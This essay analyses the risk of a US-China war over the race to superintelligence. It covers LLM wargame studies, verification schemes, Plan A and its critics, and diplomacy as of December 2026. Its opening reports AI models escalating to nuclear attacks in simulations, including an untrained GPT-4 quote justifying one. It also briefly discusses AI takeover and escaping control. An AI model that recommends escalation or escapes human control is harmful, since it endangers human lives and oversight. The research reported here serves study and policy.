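*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier experiment with much less nuclear use. In each game, copies of one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. Each of five models played ten games in each of three scenarios. All five escalated at the start, and none showed a significant reduction later, even when the game began without any conflict. In the peaceful scenario, nuclear attacks made up 7 percent of the actions of a version of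 GPT-4 without safety training, which justified one attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." The figure for GPT-3.5 was about 0.2 percent, and the standard GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

The two sets of results are hard to compare. Rivera and colleagues counted nuclear attacks as a share of all actions, while Payne counted the games that included at least one. Payne's scenarios also began in a crisis between two nuclear powers, which left the models fewer peaceful options.

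Simple changes can make models much less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated its nuclear attacks. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. A test of one small model can't justify that conclusion, but it does show that a model's aggression depends heavily on how people set it up.

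Researchers don't yet know why models escalate. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also ran a game between AI-led nuclear states, and call for research into the cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the cause is the training material. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve at length, with little on accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private.

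For this reason, Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about human leaders. Payne cites a comparison that supports them, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise finds that abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. The experiments matter more if governments use such models as advisers, because a model that never suggests a concession could narrow a president's choices even if it controls no weapons.

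### Crises played by people

Games with human players avoid this problem but have others. *Intelligence Rising* is a game about the race to advanced AI. Teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In "quite a few" of them, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Taiwan came up often, usually when a blockade slowed American AI research, but it rarely decided the outcome.

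Fighting never improved the outcome of the games. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to rush their AI into use. The organisers also found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up conventional forces, perhaps because players could do it in secret.

These findings rest on the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran it, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked in AI or worried about its dangers, so they may have taken superintelligence more seriously than most ministers would. Players also risked nothing by starting a war. The games are good evidence that informed people find an attack by the state that is behind a natural move, but they can't show how often a real government would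 attack.

### How many people would die

Estimates of deaths in a large nuclear war differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mainly because they count different causes of death. In 2019 researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between Russia and NATO and estimated that it would kill 34 million people and injure 57 million within a few hours. They left out deaths from radioactive fallout, hunger and the collapse of medical care.

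Hunger could kill far more people than the explosions. In 2022 the climate scientists Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that fires in cities during a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests for years. In their model, the explosions kill 360 million people, and more than 5 billion starve within two years. Even a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small nuclear weapons kills 27 million people directly in the model and about 255 million through hunger.

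Other scientists dispute the amount of soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires from a war between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the world much. Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little fuel and had not let the fires burn long enough. The famine figures also assume that countries stop trading food, and would be lower if governments rationed and shared what was left.

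China has far fewer warheads than Russia, so a war between the United States and China would probably use fewer weapons than the largest of these cases. It could still kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. Countries outside the AI race might lose more people to hunger than the two powers lose in the fighting.

### Why the fighting might stop

Nuclear-armed states have fought each other before and kept the fighting limited. Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans over Korea in the early 1950s, and neither government publicised it. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969. India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999 and attacked each other again in May 2025. None of these clashes led to the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders chose limited targets, hid what they could, and accepted results short of victory.

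The world has gone 80 years without a nuclear war, which is reassuring, but the record is short. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the world would still have had about a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for that long. At 4 percent a year, the chance would have been below 4 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk, but not against one that would probably lead to war within a century. Payne adds that people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use, so the taboo against using these weapons may be weaker than it looks.

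National survival was also not at stake in most of these clashes. Pakistan could lose a mountain ridge and remain an independent nuclear power. If Chinese leaders thought that an American superintelligence would end their state's independence, they would have less to lose by continuing to fight.

Sabotage is in one respect easier to stop than a war over land, because the attacker gets what it wants as soon as the project is delayed and has no territory to hold afterwards. The victim can rebuild its data centres without recapturing anything. Both governments could therefore stop early and tell their people that they had succeeded. But if the American company later resumed its work, Chinese leaders would again have to decide whether to sabotage it.

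## Agreements and assurances that could prevent the war

To remove the reason for attacking, the two governments would have to agree on what each may do with AI, preferably before a crisis. Some proposals would slow the race. Others would let it continue but try to make the leader less threatening, or an attack on it less tempting.

### Checking a joint slowdown

An agreement to slow AI development depends on evidence that both sides are keeping it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous kinds of AI research, but people could keep using existing AI applications.

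Chips are the easiest thing to check. A few companies design advanced chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors at the factories could record where each new chip goes. For chips already in use, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leaves. Governments could start this as soon as they agreed to admit the inspectors. Later, chips might carry a mechanism that proves their location remotely. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the United States has already tried one-sided tracking to see whether shipments ended up in China.

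Electricity use helps inspectors find undeclared data centres. An advanced AI chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A thousand chips need only 1.4 megawatts, so a site that size could be mistaken for a factory. Power use also doesn't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

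Inspectors could learn what the chips are doing by monitoring the data going in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. They would turn the data into hashes, short codes that hide the data but would no longer match it if anyone altered it. An auditor could later pick some of the codes and demand the original data, which a secure facility would check without exposing the owner's secrets. An auditor who checked 1 percent of the records at random would have a 99 percent chance of catching a forbidden project that left traces in 500 records, but only a 1 percent chance if it left traces in one.

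Undeclared chips would escape these checks. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the group's plan. Suppose a state hid 1.5 percent of its chips. If λ in Ord's equation is one-half, the state could do research with them about 12 percent as fast as with its whole stock. But if better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a given model every year, then in about six years the hidden chips could train a model that today would require the whole stock. A verified slowdown would therefore become harder to enforce the longer it lasted.

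Inspectors can't directly measure what researchers know, so they would also need insiders to share information. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that companies' own reports can't replace outside oversight, and recommends protecting whistleblowers. Weapons are harder to inspect than laboratories. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. A state could accept limits on training and still put its existing models into drones and missiles.

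### What inspections give away

Inspections can also make a state less safe. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look nearly identical and are used throughout the economy, so inspectors who could catch a violation would also see commercial and military secrets. Nuclear inspections are less intrusive, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces. IAPS's *After Mythos* warns that an adversary with access to model weights, algorithms or data centres could copy American capabilities or exploit weaknesses in systems already in use. A register of data centres would also give an attacker a list of targets, which has become a more serious worry since the drone attacks in the Gulf and Russia.

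Vaynman and Volpe think governments should try to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, instead of trying to limit AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would set standards for AI in weapons, such as distinct hardware, isolated networks or digital watermarks that civilian models lack. Rivals could then see more of each other's military AI and might later agree to limit it.

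Policy choices have separated military and civilian technology before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept launching large liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI companies to have reasons to join a cartel, including government contracts and access to markets otherwise closed to them.

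The cartel would do little about a race to superintelligence, because its standards wouldn't slow the civilian laboratories whose lead frightens rivals. Armies could also cheat easily by running an ordinary commercial model without the watermark, and the Pentagon already gives its staff ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Vaynman and Volpe assume that neither power will get far enough ahead to reshape the international order. If that holds, their cartel could make an ordinary arms race less dangerous, but being able to recognise a rival's weapons would do little to reassure a state if that rival was about to automate AI research.

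### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and known as Plan A. It is a year-by-year story, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can inspect. They forbid intelligence explosions and make frontier research public, which leaves much less for spies to steal.

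Under the plan, both countries limit how capable AI can be and raise the limit together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use them to work out how to control anything stronger. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The pause isn't permanent, partly because arms treaties tend to collapse and partly because hidden chips become more dangerous with time.

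Under Plan A, both countries also cap economic growth at one doubling a year, because differences in growth rates compound. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 150 percent a year and the other by 100 percent, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years.

In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explained how the deal would enforce itself. Each side would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without killing anyone, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each side's chips would also have off switches that the other controlled. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose the computing power they had added since signing it. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

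Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the pause would make a breakdown more dangerous, because the world would keep building chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

| Year the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
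|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 14 hours |

Under Plan A, the threat of destruction is supposed to prevent cheating, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry it out. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. Under nuclear deterrence, the fear of such an exchange stops either side from starting one, whereas Plan A depends on the victim of cheating being willing to start one.

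China might also end up weaker by punishing the United States. In the plan's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent. After mutual destruction, both would rely on stored chips, and the American advantage would grow to ten to one, from less than two to one. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems order the destruction automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone intervened.

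Forethought would rather start by freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly, so that a breakdown of the agreement would be less explosive. But better software can leak to hidden projects, and might produce models whose reasoning people can't read.

Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach the point of destruction. In one episode of the story, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's breakthrough and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other over the phone. A defender of the plan agrees that a better procedure would help, but argues that even this arrangement is better than the present one.

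The two governments would also have to agree on who gains from a deal, a disagreement that inspectors can't resolve. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that sharing algorithms and letting Chinese companies catch up would make the deal attractive to China and hard for the United States to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to China like containment.

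According to Friedman, the plan's creators give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of adoption and about a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. Even if the chance of adoption is 15 percent, the chance that the plan is adopted and still works a decade later is only about 8 percent.

### The case for keeping a lead

Amodei and others who want democracies to stay ahead object to any slowdown that would let China take the lead. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but shares part of this concern. If the deal collapsed after China had caught up, China might win the race that followed and gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would probably produce a single global dictator. But Forethought thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI taking over by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

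Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. The record of copying and distillation gives this some support. If Chinese companies could advance only half as fast without new American work to copy, a seven-month American lead would last 14 months after American companies stopped completely. That would be enough time to test China's response, but not enough for the decade of research in Plan A.

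### Promises a stronger state could keep

A leader that kept its advantage could still try to convince its rivals that they would be safe. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller lists technology exchanges and more openness as possible reassurances. He thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well, and when neither side has much reason to break the agreement. But a leader with a decisive advantage might have nothing to fear from breaking an agreement.

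The more a leader offers to share, the less a rival has to trust it. In the earlier bargaining example, a laggard that expected a restrained leader to let it keep 40 percent of the future stake would choose peace if it thought the chance of restraint was at least 42 percent. If the leader offered 60 percent, a 28 percent chance would be enough. The offer still has to be believable, and a leader could make it more believable by giving up the ability to break its word.

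One option might be for the leading state to build its promise into its AI by training the system to refuse to attack any state that was keeping the agreement. Plan A goes further and eventually gives trusted AI the final say over launching nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders continue to run ordinary policy.

A rival could rely on such a limit only if it worked in situations nobody had tested, if the system it had inspected was the one actually in use, and if the leader couldn't later retrain or replace it. Suppose the laggard gave these conditions chances of 80, 80 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones held. It would then estimate a 38 percent chance of restraint, slightly too low for peace in the 40 percent example. Raising the last figure to 70 percent would raise the overall chance to 45 percent, which would be enough.

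METR's review of Anthropic suggests that nobody can yet offer odds like these with confidence. Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it, and a rival allowed to inspect the weights closely would have a chance to steal them.

Off switches held by the rival are a more promising way to bind a future government, because inspectors can examine the hardware and the switches don't depend on the AI's goals. But the rival could use them in an unrelated dispute. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than the leader's, China might gain by shutting down both countries' data centres. The leader could also secretly disable the switches or build a reserve of chips without them. Mueller observes that a state can't maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

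### Restraint and resilience

As an alternative to threats of sabotage, Mazarr proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other, avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its AI industry and vital services. An attacker would then expect to achieve little and to face retaliation, as in the Cold War.

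The promises would help most when neither side was desperate, because a state would be most likely to break them if it believed it was about to lose its independence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps that give neither side an absolute advantage, but accepts that crossing a single profound threshold could change governments' calculations. Trying to stay level could also keep the race going if each side sought a lead as a margin of safety.

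Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, AGI Rideout, aims to get the United States through the arrival of AGI without disaster, however AI development proceeds. The United States would neither try to win the race to AGI nor try to slow it. According to an anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the strategy includes a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch for dangerous military uses of AI and help the armed forces counter them quickly. The United States could start without China's consent. Many of the protective measures would not threaten anyone, so they are less likely to worsen the security dilemma.

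The review's most serious objection is that a country can't ride out a change that keeps accelerating. If a rival's AI improved itself within weeks, new defences might arrive too late, and surviving the first shock would only postpone defeat. According to the review, Chinese leaders might also see better-protected American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. Rideout therefore works better in a gradual contest than against the sudden shift most likely to provoke a preventive war.

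Hotlines could help contain a crisis that had already begun. CNAS (2025) recommended working with other countries, including adversaries, on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen. If sabotage of an AI laboratory spread to hospitals, a call might convince the victim that the attacker hadn't meant to hit the hospitals. But the caller could be lying, and a hotline wouldn't change what either side expects to lose by waiting.

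### What governments had agreed by December 2026

At a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments said the next exchange would take place in November or earlier. It is unclear whether that exchange took place. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating limits on ASI.

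The Trump-Xi summit produced no binding agreement. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump intended to leave American regulation as it was. A channel for communicating about incidents could still prevent a misunderstanding, and regular talks might lead to stronger commitments.

Four days later, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes the accord as voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord might make American AI less likely to escape control, but it doesn't include China or slow the race.

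Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to this race, did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

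Two broader efforts were still only proposals in early December. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Burnham's office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach further than the Paris Call if both accepted it.

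None of these initiatives, as announced, limits what a state's own armed forces may do with AI. The UN framework or the Manchester Compact could in principle do so, but neither has an agreed text. The closest the United States and China have come to such a limit is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It leaves both countries free to use AI to hunt for each other's submarines, break into each other's networks and choose targets for a first strike.
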